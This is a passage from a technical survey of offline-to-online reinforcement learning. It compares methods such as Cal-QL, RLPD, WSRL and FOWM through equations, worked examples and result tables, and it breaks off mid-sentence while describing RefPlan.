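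Results on random datasets deserve particular caution. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reran BOORL, a fine-tuning method, with its official code and recommended settings. On random data from a two-legged walker, the rerun scored 4.3 after 200,000 steps and 0.1 after 300,000, while BOORL's original paper reports 93.6 after 200,000. Another method, SO2, scored 36.9 in the rerun and 62.9 in its own paper, both after 100,000 steps. PTGOOD has no official code to rerun, and its lead over the best rival was largest on Hopper and Walker with random data, so those datasets would be a good place to start a replication.

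## Fine-tuning without a model: optimism, calibration and mixed data

PTGOOD beat Cal-QL, PEX and PROTO on datasets too poor to yield a good policy offline. Model-free methods do well with better data, and there is a serious argument that fine-tuning doesn't need a planner. An agent that can act corrects overvalued actions by trying them, and a Q-function already estimates an action's long-term return in one pass through a network. On this view, agents that fail at fine-tuning do so mostly because offline training leaves the Q-values on the wrong scale and the network extrapolates without limit to actions missing from the data. Both problems have simple fixes.

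### Why pessimism causes an early drop

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method, trains its Q-function by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand term is the usual Bellman error, where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The bracket on the left lowers the values of actions the learned policy would choose and raises those of recorded actions, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

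*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens to these values when fine-tuning begins. In its test task, a simulated robot arm picks up an object using camera images and earns a reward only if it succeeds. After offline training, four methods reached about half of the maximum score. Three then improved slowly, but CQL's performance collapsed as soon as fine-tuning began, and the agent took many steps to return to its initial score. CQL's Q-values had been far below the true returns, and its performance recovered while they rose to the right range.

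CQL's underestimates cause trouble during fine-tuning because new data correct them unevenly. If every value were too low by the same amount, the ranking of actions would be unchanged. Suppose the pretrained policy's action in some state is worth 50 but CQL estimates it at 20. The agent tries an action worth 30, and the new data raise its estimate to nearly 30. The worse action now has the higher estimate, so the policy moves toward it and stays there until the agent has also corrected the original action's estimate.

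Dropping the pessimism when fine-tuning starts is not a reliable fix. When Nakamoto and colleagues pretrained with CQL and then switched to SAC, the average score over eleven tasks fell from 42 to 29.

### Calibrated values

Cal-QL changes one term of CQL's objective. It picks a reference policy $\mu$, in practice the behaviour policy, and stops lowering a Q-value once it is below the reference policy's value $V^\mu(s)$:

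$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\mu(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

When $Q(s,a)$ is smaller than $V^\mu(s)$, the maximum no longer depends on $Q$, so minimizing it does not push $Q$ down further. One simple way to estimate $V^\mu(s)$ is to add up the recorded rewards from $s$ to the end of the trajectory. Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function calibrated if the average value it gives the policy's actions is at least $V^\mu(s)$ in every state of the data.

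If the behaviour policy earned 35 in the example above, the pretrained action would keep a value of about 35 instead of 20, and the action worth 30 would no longer look better. An action worth 40 might still look better, so the protection depends on how well the reference policy performs.

A short identity shows why an agent needs both a floor and some pessimism. If $V^*$ is the best possible value and $V^{\pi}$ that of the current policy, then

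$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \big[V^*(s) - \max_a Q(s,a)\big] + \big[\max_a Q(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

The left side is the regret, the return lost by not acting optimally. The floor limits the first bracket, which grows when value estimates are too low, and pessimism limits the second, which grows when they are too high.

These are scores out of 100 before and after fine-tuning for four of the eleven tasks, along with the average over all eleven. IQL is an offline method that learns its values only from recorded actions.

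| Task | CQL | CQL, then SAC | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 25 → 87 | 36 → 0 | 40 → 59 | 33 → **95** |
| Four jobs in a kitchen | 13 → 34 | 21 → 6 | 57 → 50 | 22 → **68** |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 48 → 10 | 88 → 92 | 79 → **99** |
| Robot hand moving a ball | 6 → 69 | 1 → 0 | 6 → 45 | 3 → **98** |
| Average of eleven tasks | 42 → 71 | 42 → 29 | 50 → 69 | 44 → **90** |

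Cal-QL also had the lowest average regret, 0.22 on a scale where 1 is the worst, compared with 0.38 for IQL. Nakamoto and colleagues note that it achieved this without explicit exploration.

Cal-QL's benefit over CQL depends on the data. On a narrow maze dataset, in which a scripted controller always walked from one fixed point to another, CQL's values were much too low and its performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL moved smoothly into fine-tuning. On a dataset with wide coverage, the two methods behaved the same because the floor almost never applied. Nakamoto and colleagues expect the same when the behaviour policy is random, because CQL's estimates are already above that policy's low value. Cal-QL is then equivalent to CQL, which fits Cal-QL's poor results on PTGOOD's random datasets.

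### Mixing old and new data

RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data) does no offline training. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, start SAC from random weights and make a few changes. Every training batch is half old data and half new. The agent also makes many updates per real step, often 20 instead of one, which tends to cause overfitting. To counter this, it trains ten Q-networks toward a shared target

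$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i \in \mathcal{Z}} Q_i(s', a')$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a random choice of one or two of the networks.

The most important change is layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to a fixed size. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the rescaled output of the last hidden layer and $w$ the weights that turn it into a Q-value, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le c\,\|w\|$$

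where $c$ depends only on the width of the layer. No action can have a value above this limit, however unfamiliar it is. A standard network has no such limit, so its value for a torque far outside the data may be enormous. Normalisation doesn't push the values of unfamiliar actions down, so the agent remains free to try them.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 tasks, and it matched or beat the best earlier method for each group of tasks. It solved all six mazes for the four-legged robot within 300,000 steps, less than a third of the usual budget. To see how much the normalisation contributes, they cut the robot-hand data from 500 trajectories to the 22 that came from human demonstrators. RLPD still outperformed earlier methods, but without normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

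Mixing offline and new data equally matters most when there is a lot of mediocre offline data. When Ball and colleagues added new transitions to a replay buffer that already held a large mediocre dataset, learning sped up at first and then stalled, probably because the batches contained too little new data. The exact mixing proportion made little difference.

RLPD's weakness is that it begins with a random policy. In a comparison with three random seeds, Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same network design and 20 updates per step as RLPD. Cal-QL generally did as well as RLPD or better by the end and lost less return during training. On a physical robot, the return lost during training may matter more than the final score. Even so, *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm.

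### Keeping the pretrained policy

PEX, from *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. As *A Non-Monolithic Policy Approach of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the rule, each policy proposes one action, and the agent picks between $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability

$$P(a_i) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\tau)}{\exp(Q(s,a_1)/\tau) + \exp(Q(s,a_2)/\tau)}$$

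With Q-values of 10 and 8 and a temperature $\tau$ of 2, the agent takes the action with the higher Q-value 73% of the time. It cannot forget the old policy, but it can still choose badly if the Q-values are wrong. In tests by Mark and colleagues, PEX scored 91 on one kitchen task and 0 on opening a door with a robot hand.

*PROTO* (2023) starts from the pretrained policy and limits how far each update can move it. The new policy maximises

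$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot|s)\big)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the previous policy and $\alpha$ shrinks over time. Because the reference policy moves as well, the agent can eventually travel far from its starting point.

Warm-start RL (WSRL) takes the opposite approach to RLPD and discards the offline dataset, which *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) argues is not needed during fine-tuning. The pretrained policy first collects some transitions without any training, and the agent then fine-tunes on new data alone with an ordinary online algorithm. The warm-up transitions come from states the policy visits, so they correct the Q-function's scale before the policy starts to change.

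### Which to keep, the policy or the data

WSRL and RLPD each win by a wide margin on some tasks. Li and colleagues found WSRL far ahead on a large maze and RLPD far ahead when a robot hand had to move a ball. Their explanation starts from two averages, the return $J(\pi_0)$ of the pretrained policy and the return $J(\pi_D)$ of the trajectories in the dataset. If $J^*_{\text{off}}$ is the larger of the two, the best return during fine-tuning splits into three parts:

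$$\max_n J(\pi_n) = J^*_{\text{off}} + \big[\min_n J(\pi_n) - J^*_{\text{off}}\big] + \big[\max_n J(\pi_n) - \min_n J(\pi_n)\big]$$

An agent that starts with a return of 60, drops to 40 and climbs to 90 has a final return of 60 − 20 + 50. Li and colleagues call the second term stability and the third plasticity. Because this equation holds for any run, their prediction comes from their rule of protecting whichever has the higher average return, the pretrained policy or the offline dataset.

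They tested this on 21 datasets with three ways of pretraining and ten seeds each. To preserve the policy, the agent either warmed up for 5,000 steps or kept the pessimism or constraint from offline training. To preserve the data, it drew half of each batch from the offline dataset, with or without resetting its networks to random weights. This is how the better method of each kind compared:

| | Policy better than data (32 settings) | About equal (8) | Data better than policy (23) |
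|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy won | **24** | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | **2** | 3 |
| Preserving the data won | 2 | 4 | **19** |

Comparing the average returns of the policy and the dataset correctly predicts which one to preserve in 45 of the 63 settings. Always preserving the policy would have been right in 27, and always preserving the data in 25. The comparison is easy to apply because the dataset's return is already recorded and measuring the policy's takes a few episodes. Using learned Q-values instead of returns cut the share of correct predictions from 71% to 51%, and 30% of the predictions were the opposite of the result.

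When the policy was a stronger source than the offline data, warming up beat continued offline regularisation in 27 of 32 settings, and regularisation won only if the policy was already close to optimal. When the data were stronger, resetting the networks helped in 13 of 23 settings, even though it destroyed the starting performance. In a representative case of this kind, an agent that warmed up and ignored the offline data developed squared Bellman errors above 1,000 on the offline transitions, and its Q-values diverged. Where the policy was stronger, the errors peaked near 100 and the Q-values stayed stable.

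PTGOOD's random datasets fall in the category where the policy is better than the data, and the Naive agent beat the agent without pretraining on six of seven combinations, which agrees with the rule. But Li and colleagues compared ways of preserving what the agent already has, not ways of choosing where to explore. Average return also doesn't measure coverage, which they leave to future work. Two datasets of stumbles can have the same average return even if one of them contains a few full strides, which would be very useful for fine-tuning.

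### Whether a pretrained Q-function helps

WSRL keeps both the pretrained policy and its Q-function. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Q-function is worth keeping. They trained a policy to imitate 10 to 100 demonstrations of a robot-arm task, then fine-tuned it with either a Q-function trained on the same data or a random one.

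Both versions used an algorithm called EXPO. It samples eight actions $a_i$ from the imitation policy, a small second network adjusts each one slightly to give $\tilde a_i$, and the agent executes the action with the highest Q-value:

$$a = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \tilde a_1, \dots, a_8, \tilde a_8\}} Q(s,a)$$

Pretraining the Q-function gave little or no benefit on six tasks. It slowed learning on several of them, and where it helped early on, the advantage later disappeared. The result was the same with 20 updates per step and with RLPD in place of EXPO.

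Dong and colleagues' explanation is that offline training estimates the value of actions if the agent follows the imitation policy afterwards, whereas fine-tuning needs their value under the better policy it is heading for. To test this, they trained an imitation policy to a success rate near 100% and trained its Q-function to convergence. Its rankings of actions were close to those from the Q-functions of fully trained agents, but still differed somewhat. Three ways of optimising the policy against the Q-function offline did not close the gap.

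A second problem is that a single policy proposes nearly the same action every time it sees a state. A Q-function trained on its trajectories learns how good the state is but hardly anything about how actions differ. The proposed remedy is to train several policies on the same demonstrations, run each in the environment and start fine-tuning from the pooled transitions. Success rates averaged 1.26 times those with a pretrained Q-function, and five extra policies worked best among the numbers tested. The method needs 20 to 200 additional trajectories, which count as real interaction. The evidence covers small sets of expert demonstrations with three seeds per task, so it doesn't show whether the method also beats a pretrained Q-function on the larger mixed datasets where Cal-QL did well.

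### Optimism about actions and states

The additional policies help because they try a wider range of actions. Optimistic methods create that range on purpose. Mark, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Offline Policies with Optimistic Action Selection*, leave the pessimistic training objective as it is and change only the way the agent acts, so that it favours actions with higher Q-values. In its simplest form, such a rule samples candidates from the policy and takes

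$$a = \arg\max_{a_i \sim \pi(\cdot|s)} Q(s,a_i)$$

and with an ensemble of Q-functions, the upper confidence bound $\mu_Q + \lambda\sigma_Q$ can replace $Q$. They report 56% higher returns on average than the alternatives. In the later tests by Nakamoto and colleagues, where the method appears as O3F, it improved two medium-sized mazes to 97 and 99 but fell from 59 to 28 and from 68 to 1 on two large ones. Acting on the highest estimate is risky when a reward is many steps away, because the agent may need a long time to find out that the estimate was wrong.

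*A Simple Unified Uncertainty-Guided Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a limit on how far the agent may stray:

$$\max_a\; Q(s,a) + \beta\, U(s,a) \quad \text{with } \|a - \pi(s)\|^2 \le \delta$$

Here $U$ measures uncertainty. A good $\beta$ is hard to find because Q-values and uncertainties have different scales on every task. The method avoids using $\beta$ by shortlisting candidate actions on one quantity and choosing among them on the other. After pessimistic training, it shortlists by uncertainty because the Q-values of unfamiliar actions are artificially low.

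Offline retraining, the 2023 method of Mark and colleagues with separate policies for collecting data and for evaluation, puts the optimism in the exploring policy's reward, as an RND bonus. When the budget runs out, the pessimistic training of the final policy uses everything collected so far and the task reward alone:

$$\pi_{\text{final}} = \text{OfflineRL}\big(D_{\pi_b} \cup D_{\pi_o},\; r\big)$$

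In their illustration, a point moves toward a goal behind a wall. The recorded route goes over the wall, but the shortest one goes under it. Without a bonus, the agent stays near the recorded route. With a bonus for rarely visited states, weighted at five times the goal reward, it goes under the wall and reaches the goal, but then keeps wandering because unexplored corners give more reward than the goal. The data it collects still include a route under the wall, and the retrained policy finds the shortest path.

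The bonus would stop distorting the policy if it faded, but it did not fade within these budgets, and in one maze it grew during fine-tuning. Retraining raised IQL's average score over six tasks from 66.7 to 84.3, and Cal-QL's at 250,000 steps from 65.6 to 75, although Cal-QL's score on one kitchen task fell from 85 to 71.6. The gains were largest where the data did not include reaching the goal. When the demonstrations stopped after the robot hand had grasped a hammer, IQL scored 6 at driving in a nail and the retrained policy scored 104.

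Pessimism in the last stage was essential. When Mark and colleagues trained the final policy on the same data with TD3, a standard online algorithm, the Q-values exploded and the policy was useless. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for RND/DeRL's collapse on Humanoid.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning with Q Conditioned State Entropy Exploration*, keep a single policy and use a more selective bonus. Entropy here measures how evenly the agent's states are spread out. The agent trains on

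$$r(s,a) + \lambda \tanh\Big(\mathcal{H}\big(s \mid \min(Q_1(s,a),\,Q_2(s,a))\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is large if the state is far from its nearest neighbours among states with similar Q-values. A stumbling robot has visited thousands of low-value positions on the floor and few upright ones. A plain entropy bonus might pay it to find new ways of lying down, whereas this one compares an upright state mainly with other upright states. The bonus depends on the Q-value because two actions in the same state can differ greatly in worth, and a bonus based on the state's value alone would treat them alike.

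Adding the bonus improved CQL by about 13% and Cal-QL by about 8%. The $\tanh$ keeps the bonus below $\lambda$ per step, but at a discount of 0.99 the bonuses can still add up to $100\lambda$ in value. The grouping also relies on Q-values that may be wrong at the start of fine-tuning.

### What a one-step rule misses

Suppose a robot arm can push a block, which is worth about 10, or open a drawer. In the recordings the arm often opens the drawer but never reaches inside, where it would find something worth 50. The Q-networks estimate the value of pushing at 10 with a spread of 1, and of opening at 2 with a spread of 0.2. With $\lambda = 5$, the upper confidence bounds are 15 and 3, and a larger $\lambda$ only widens the gap. If the drawer were already open, the estimates for reaching inside might have a spread of 20, and the same rule would choose it. But the arm never gets that far, because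 the networks' estimates for opening the drawer are low and close together.

Bootstrapping, which trains each estimate on the estimates for the next state, can supply some of the missing foresight. If every network $i$ learns from its own prediction,

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')$$

then the spread of 20 inside the drawer becomes a spread of about 19.8 for opening it, and the bound for opening rises to about 101. Ten steps earlier the spread would still be about 18, so discounting hardly weakens the signal.

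In practice the signal is often lost. The next action $a'$ comes from the current policy, which rarely selects reaching inside if no recording shows it. Many algorithms, including RLPD, also train all their networks toward one shared target, so the networks learn the same value for opening the drawer even when their predictions about its contents differ. A reward bonus also propagates back through the Bellman equation, but the agent receives it only for states it has reached. Bootstrapping therefore looks ahead along recorded transitions. A learned model can also simulate the arm reaching inside, though its prediction there is an extrapolation too.

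Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, measured what a short search adds to a good Q-function. Their method, QWM, trains the policy and the Q-function on real transitions only, and uses a model trained on demonstrations just to choose actions. From each candidate action it predicts the next state $\hat s_1$, samples further actions there, and scores the candidate by

$$\tfrac12\big[\,Q(s_0,a) + \hat r + \lambda V(\hat s_1)\,\big]$$

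$V(\hat s_1)$ is the average of two estimates, one from the Q-values of the actions sampled there and one from looking a step further.

Adding the search to EXPO made learning faster on all three robot-arm tasks in that comparison, with the largest gains on the hardest task, a long assembly job. It also helped RLPD on three tasks. The search worked best when the agent used it both to collect data and in the final evaluation. On five tasks with camera images, using it only for data collection still improved results overall. Planning can therefore improve a strong model-free method, but it requires training a model and running a search before every action.

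The search relies very little on distant predictions. The best settings were a depth of 2 and $\lambda = 0.2$. When predicted rewards are zero, as they are until the task is complete, the Q-value of the first action has a weight of 0.5 in the score, the Q-values one step later have a weight of 0.05, and those two steps later have a weight of 0.01. Larger values of $\lambda$ slowed learning, which Dong and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors in the model and the value estimates.

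QWM also has no term for uncertainty, so it favours actions that the Q-function already rates highly. Even if the Q-function assigned the correct value of 50 to reaching into the drawer, the search would add only about 2.5 to the score of opening the drawer, bringing it to about 3.5. Pushing the block would score at least 5, so the agent would leave the drawer shut until bootstrapping had raised the Q-value of opening it.

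## FOWM: a robot planner that penalises uncertain actions

PTGOOD steers the agent toward unfamiliar actions and relies on 50,000 real steps to make up for the bad ones. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (Feng, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach for physical robot arms, which may get only 20 attempts at a task. Its method, FOWM, trains a model on recorded robot data, plans with it, and lowers the score of any plan whose outcome looks uncertain.

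### The five learned parts of TD-MPC

FOWM builds on TD-MPC, an online algorithm from 2022 that learns a model and a value function together and plans with both. A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, too many to predict at every step of every candidate plan. TD-MPC therefore compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, 50 in FOWM, called the latent state, and makes all its predictions there. It trains five networks:

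| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder $h$ | observation $s$ | latent state $z$ |
| Dynamics $d$ | $z$ and action $a$ | next latent state $z'$ |
| Reward $R$ | $z$ and $a$ | reward for this step |
| Value $Q$ | $z$ and $a$ | future return |
| Policy $\pi$ | $z$ | a suggested action |

One loss trains them all on short sequences of transitions. Leaving out the constants that weight the terms, each step contributes

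$$\|z' - \bar h(s')\|^2 + (\hat r - r)^2 + (\hat q - q)^2 - Q(z, \pi(z))$$

Here $\bar h$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder, so the dynamics network learns to predict how the encoder will represent the next real observation, without having to reconstruct the image. The reward and value errors train the encoder to keep information relevant to the task. The last term trains only the policy, toward actions with high values.

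TD-MPC chooses actions by running MPPI in the latent space. FOWM samples 512 action sequences of five steps each, about a tenth of them from the policy, and refits its sampling distribution to the 50 highest-scoring sequences. On the arm, it repeats this six times before each action. A sequence's score is its predicted rewards plus the estimated value $Q(z_h,a_h)$ of the last planned state, reached after $h$ steps.

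The real arm receives a reward only when it succeeds or, in some tasks, when it grasps the object. Until success is within five steps, nearly all of a plan's score comes from $Q$, so the planner can easily choose a plan because $Q$ overvalues its final state.

### What FOWM changes

Feng and colleagues found that pretraining TD-MPC offline and then fine-tuning it often worked badly with little data. The planner evaluates state-action pairs that are missing from the dataset, where the value, reward and dynamics networks all have to extrapolate. FOWM makes four changes to address this.

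It trains values only on recorded actions, as IQL does. The usual target $r + \gamma Q(z', \pi(z'))$ includes an action that the data may lack. FOWM replaces it with $r + \gamma V(z')$, where $V$ is a separate network that minimises

$$\big|\tau - \mathbb 1\{Q(z,a) < V(z)\}\big|\,\big(Q(z,a) - V(z)\big)^2$$

over the recorded actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, an action better than $V$ counts nine times as much as one that is worse. If the data contain two actions in a state, worth 10 and 0, $V$ settles at 9, close to the better one. With $\tau = 0.7$ it settles at 7. The policy likewise learns to imitate recorded actions, weighted by how much better than $V$ they are.

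The second change is an ensemble of five Q-networks instead of TD-MPC's two. FOWM uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates as the value, and the standard deviation of all five as a measure of uncertainty, $u_t$. The planner then subtracts this spread, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, from the score at every step:

$$\hat{\mathcal R} = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t \big(R(z_t,a_t) - \lambda u_t\big) + \gamma^h \big(Q(z_h,a_h) - \lambda u_h\big)$$

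The last change is balanced sampling, which RLPD also uses. Each batch is half old data and half new data, so when the robot has made 5 new attempts and the dataset holds 200, those 5 still make up half of what the networks learn from.

The penalty applies only during planning, so it does not distort the Q-values as CQL's pessimism does, and an operator can change $\lambda$ between attempts without retraining. Because the planner adds the spread of the Q-networks' predictions at each step, a five-step plan that opens a drawer is also penalised for their disagreement about what lies inside. Q-networks trained on a shared target don't carry that later disagreement back into their predictions for the action of opening the drawer.

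*WOMBET* (2026), which generates training data by penalised planning, gives a theoretical argument for subtracting uncertainty. It proves that the penalised score is a lower bound on the plan's real return if the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. An ensemble can't guarantee this, since its members may agree on a wrong prediction. FOWM is further from meeting this condition because it measures disagreement about values, not about the next state. Feng and colleagues accept that an ensemble of the whole model might estimate uncertainty better, but they chose the smaller ensemble because it runs fast enough on a robot.

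*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that model uncertainty is a poor signal of risk. Its experiments compared four kinds of model, each trained on the same 200 episodes of a simulated robot avoiding obstacles and used with the same planner. An ensemble of three networks made better predictions than a single network but led to worse plans.

### A penalised plan, before and after new data

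Suppose the arm can lift an object with a familiar grasp or a new one. The familiar grasp has a predicted return of 8 and a total spread of 0.5 along the plan, and the new grasp has a predicted return of 10 and a spread of 4. These are the penalised scores at the values of $\lambda$ that Feng and colleagues used on different tasks:

| Plan | Return | Spread | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
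| Familiar grasp | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 6.5 | −2 |
| New grasp, before more data | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −2 | −70 |
| New grasp, after more data | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 7 | −10 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the arm starts with the familiar grasp. Once new data have reduced the new grasp's spread to 1, the new grasp scores 9 and the planner chooses it. In general, the planner chooses the new grasp when its spread is below $0.5 + 2/\lambda$, which is 2.5 for $\lambda = 1$, about 1.2 for $\lambda = 3$ and 0.6 for $\lambda = 20$. Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared directly across tasks, because returns differ in scale. A Hopper at expert level has a value of around 320, so a penalty of 20 per unit of spread is much less severe there than in this example.

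Feng and colleagues say that the planner continues to "cautiously explore" in this way. As data arrive, uncertainty falls, the penalty shrinks, and the agent gradually gains access to better plans. A pessimistic value function's low estimates, by contrast, remain until new data correct them one by one.

### How caution can lock in

This argument holds only if new data reduce the spread of the Q-networks' estimates for the new grasp, but the arm is collecting data with the familiar one. If the Q-networks generalise between the two grasps and each attempt with the familiar grasp cuts the new grasp's spread by 10%, the spread falls from 4 to below 2.5 after five attempts. If the grasps are too different for the networks to generalise, the spread stays at 4 and the arm never tries the new grasp, even though it is better.

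The planner can escape this deadlock in two ways. Because it samples randomly, it sometimes executes an action slightly outside the familiar range, which extends that range. The familiar grasp may also turn out to be worse than estimated. If it keeps slipping and its estimated value drops from 8 to 5, its score at $\lambda = 1$ becomes 4.5, and the planner picks the new grasp, which scores 6. The planner is therefore most likely to stay stuck when the familiar behaviour is mediocre but reliable.

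Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, proved a version of this for bandits, problems with one state and a few actions, or arms. They compare two rules that put a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. UCB picks the arm with the highest upper end, and LCB the one with the highest lower end. The half-width of the interval after $n$ observations is

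$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $K$ arms and a small error probability $\delta$. Take two arms and $\delta = 0.05$. Arm A has 100 recorded rewards that average 0.5, and arm B has 4 that average 0.7. The lower ends are 0.36 for A and 0.02 for B, so LCB picks A. Every further pull of A can only raise its lower end, since the rule keeps the best bound found so far, and B's stays at 0.02. LCB therefore never tries B, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The loss of UCB grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

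But optimism loses more reward at the start. If B's recorded average were 0.3 and correct, its upper end would begin at 0.98, and UCB would pull this worse arm 13 times before switching. An agent with only 10 rounds would spend all of them on it. Sentenac and colleagues conclude that pessimism suits short interactions and optimism long ones. Their algorithm starts close to LCB and makes a UCB choice only when it has accumulated enough reward to cover the possible loss.

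This supports FOWM's choice for a real arm, which gets 20 attempts after 120 to 216 recorded ones. But the result concerns reward lost during learning. If only the final policy matters, as in the objective of McInroe and colleagues, a failed attempt does less harm and exploration is more useful. FOWM could follow the same schedule by lowering $\lambda$ from one attempt to the next. Feng and colleagues kept $\lambda$ constant within each task.

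### Results in simulation

Feng and colleagues tested FOWM on nine simulated combinations of task and dataset with five seeds each. In four of them an arm pushes or picks up a cube, using camera images. The others are two datasets from the same maze for a four-legged robot, two Hopper datasets and a quadruped that has to walk at a set speed. They compared FOWM with IQL and with plain TD-MPC pretrained on the same data. These are the average scores before and after fine-tuning, grouped by type of task:

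| Tasks | Plain TD-MPC | IQL | FOWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (4) | 18.3 → **77.8** | 15.3 → 18.5 | 20.0 → 74.3 |
| Maze (2) | 0 → 79.5 | 58.0 → 84.0 | 66.5 → **92.5** |
| Hopper (2) | 7.1 → 12.4 | 71.4 → 88.8 | 67.0 → **97.1** |
| Quadruped (1) | 18.5 → 1.2 | 19.1 → 19.2 | 67.2 → **85.8** |
| All nine | 11.8 → 55.1 | 37.7 → 48.7 | 46.0 → **84.7** |

Of the three, only FOWM did well on every type of task. But its lead over plain TD-MPC after fine-tuning comes almost entirely from Hopper and the quadruped, where plain TD-MPC failed. On the arm tasks, plain TD-MPC finished slightly ahead, and on one pushing dataset it reached 80 against FOWM's 64. An agent that can correct its mistakes through trial and error may not need the penalty when those mistakes do little harm and the reward is informative, as in the simulated arm tasks.

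Feng and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on the Hopper and maze tasks and found that each helped. Balanced sampling sped up fine-tuning, and the other three improved results both before and after it. When they varied $\lambda$, some penalty was almost always better than none, but $\lambda = 20$ hurt fine-tuning in some cases. Lock-in would produce this effect, although they did not track whether the spread of the avoided actions stayed high.

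They used a $\lambda$ of 1 for the arm and the quadruped, 3 for the maze and 20 for Hopper. They say it is easy to tune because changing it requires no retraining. But comparing several values on a physical robot uses up some of the 20 available attempts.

### Twenty attempts on a real arm

On a physical arm, Feng and colleagues tested three tasks: moving a held object over a target, picking up an object, and putting a pot in a toy sink. The success rates below come from two training runs per method:

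| Task | Recorded attempts | Plain TD-MPC after 0, 10 and 20 new attempts | FOWM after 0, 10 and 20 new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 120 | 50%, 67%, 78% | 72%, 94%, 89% |
| Pick | 200 | 0%, 28%, 28% | 0%, 33%, 50% |
| Kitchen | 216 | 0%, 33%, 61% | 11%, 56%, 78% |

TD-MPC trained from scratch never succeeded at any of the three tasks. The percentages are consistent with 18 test attempts per entry, which would mean that FOWM ended with 39 successes out of 54 overall and plain TD-MPC with 30. FOWM is probably better, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

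They then changed each task after pretraining, so that the robot had to adapt to something missing from its recordings:

| Change | Before | After 10 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, with a second red object on the table | 22% | 22% | 62% |
| Reach, holding a ketchup bottle | 44% | 44% | 78% |
| Pick, with two other objects nearby | 22% | 56% | 67% |
| Pick, with a green object instead of a red one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
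| Kitchen, with a teapot of a similar colour | 0% | 50% | 67% |

Success on picking rose from 22% to 67%, or from 4 to 12 successes out of 18. The method failed on the green object, which also had eight sides instead of six. Feng and colleagues explain that transfer may fail if the initial model earns no reward. The kitchen task also started at 0%, but the robot could earn half the reward for grasping the pot. Picking has the same partial reward, but an arm trained only on a red object may never have grasped the green one. Without any reward, the value networks have nothing to learn from, and lowering the penalty would only make the arm fail in more varied ways.

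The recordings themselves mattered a great deal. On the reach task, Feng and colleagues compared data from an imitation policy with the same data plus 20 exploratory trajectories:

| Data for FOWM | Before | After 10 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 imitation | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 100 imitation | 0% | 61% | 89% |
| 50 imitation, 20 exploratory | 33% | 61% | 89% |
| 100 imitation, 20 exploratory | 72% | 94% | 89% |

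Adding 20 exploratory trajectories to 50 ordinary ones gave a better start than adding 50 more ordinary ones. The imitation policy succeeded about half of the time, so a planner trained on its data alone did worse than the policy did. The exploratory trajectories probably helped because they include bad actions, from which the value networks learn what to avoid instead of extrapolating.

It is unclear how hard such data are to get, because the paper gives two accounts of where the 20 trajectories came from. According to the main text, they were left over from an early experiment with a reinforcement learning agent, so they would have taken no extra work to collect. According to the appendix, a person steered the arm at random, sometimes trying to cross the edge of its workspace.

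### Averaging over plausible models

A penalty counts against every uncertain plan. An agent could instead work out what to do under each explanation consistent with its data, then combine the answers. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RefPlan, which adds planning to a policy trained by any offline algorithm.

RefPlan trains a network that reads the episode so far and outputs a probability distribution over a variable $m$, which stands for how the environment might behave. A second network predicts the next state and reward given $m$. When acting, the agent draws several values $m_1, \dots, m_n$ from the distribution, samples action sequences from the offline policy and scores every sequence $a^i$ under every $m_j$. The plan is

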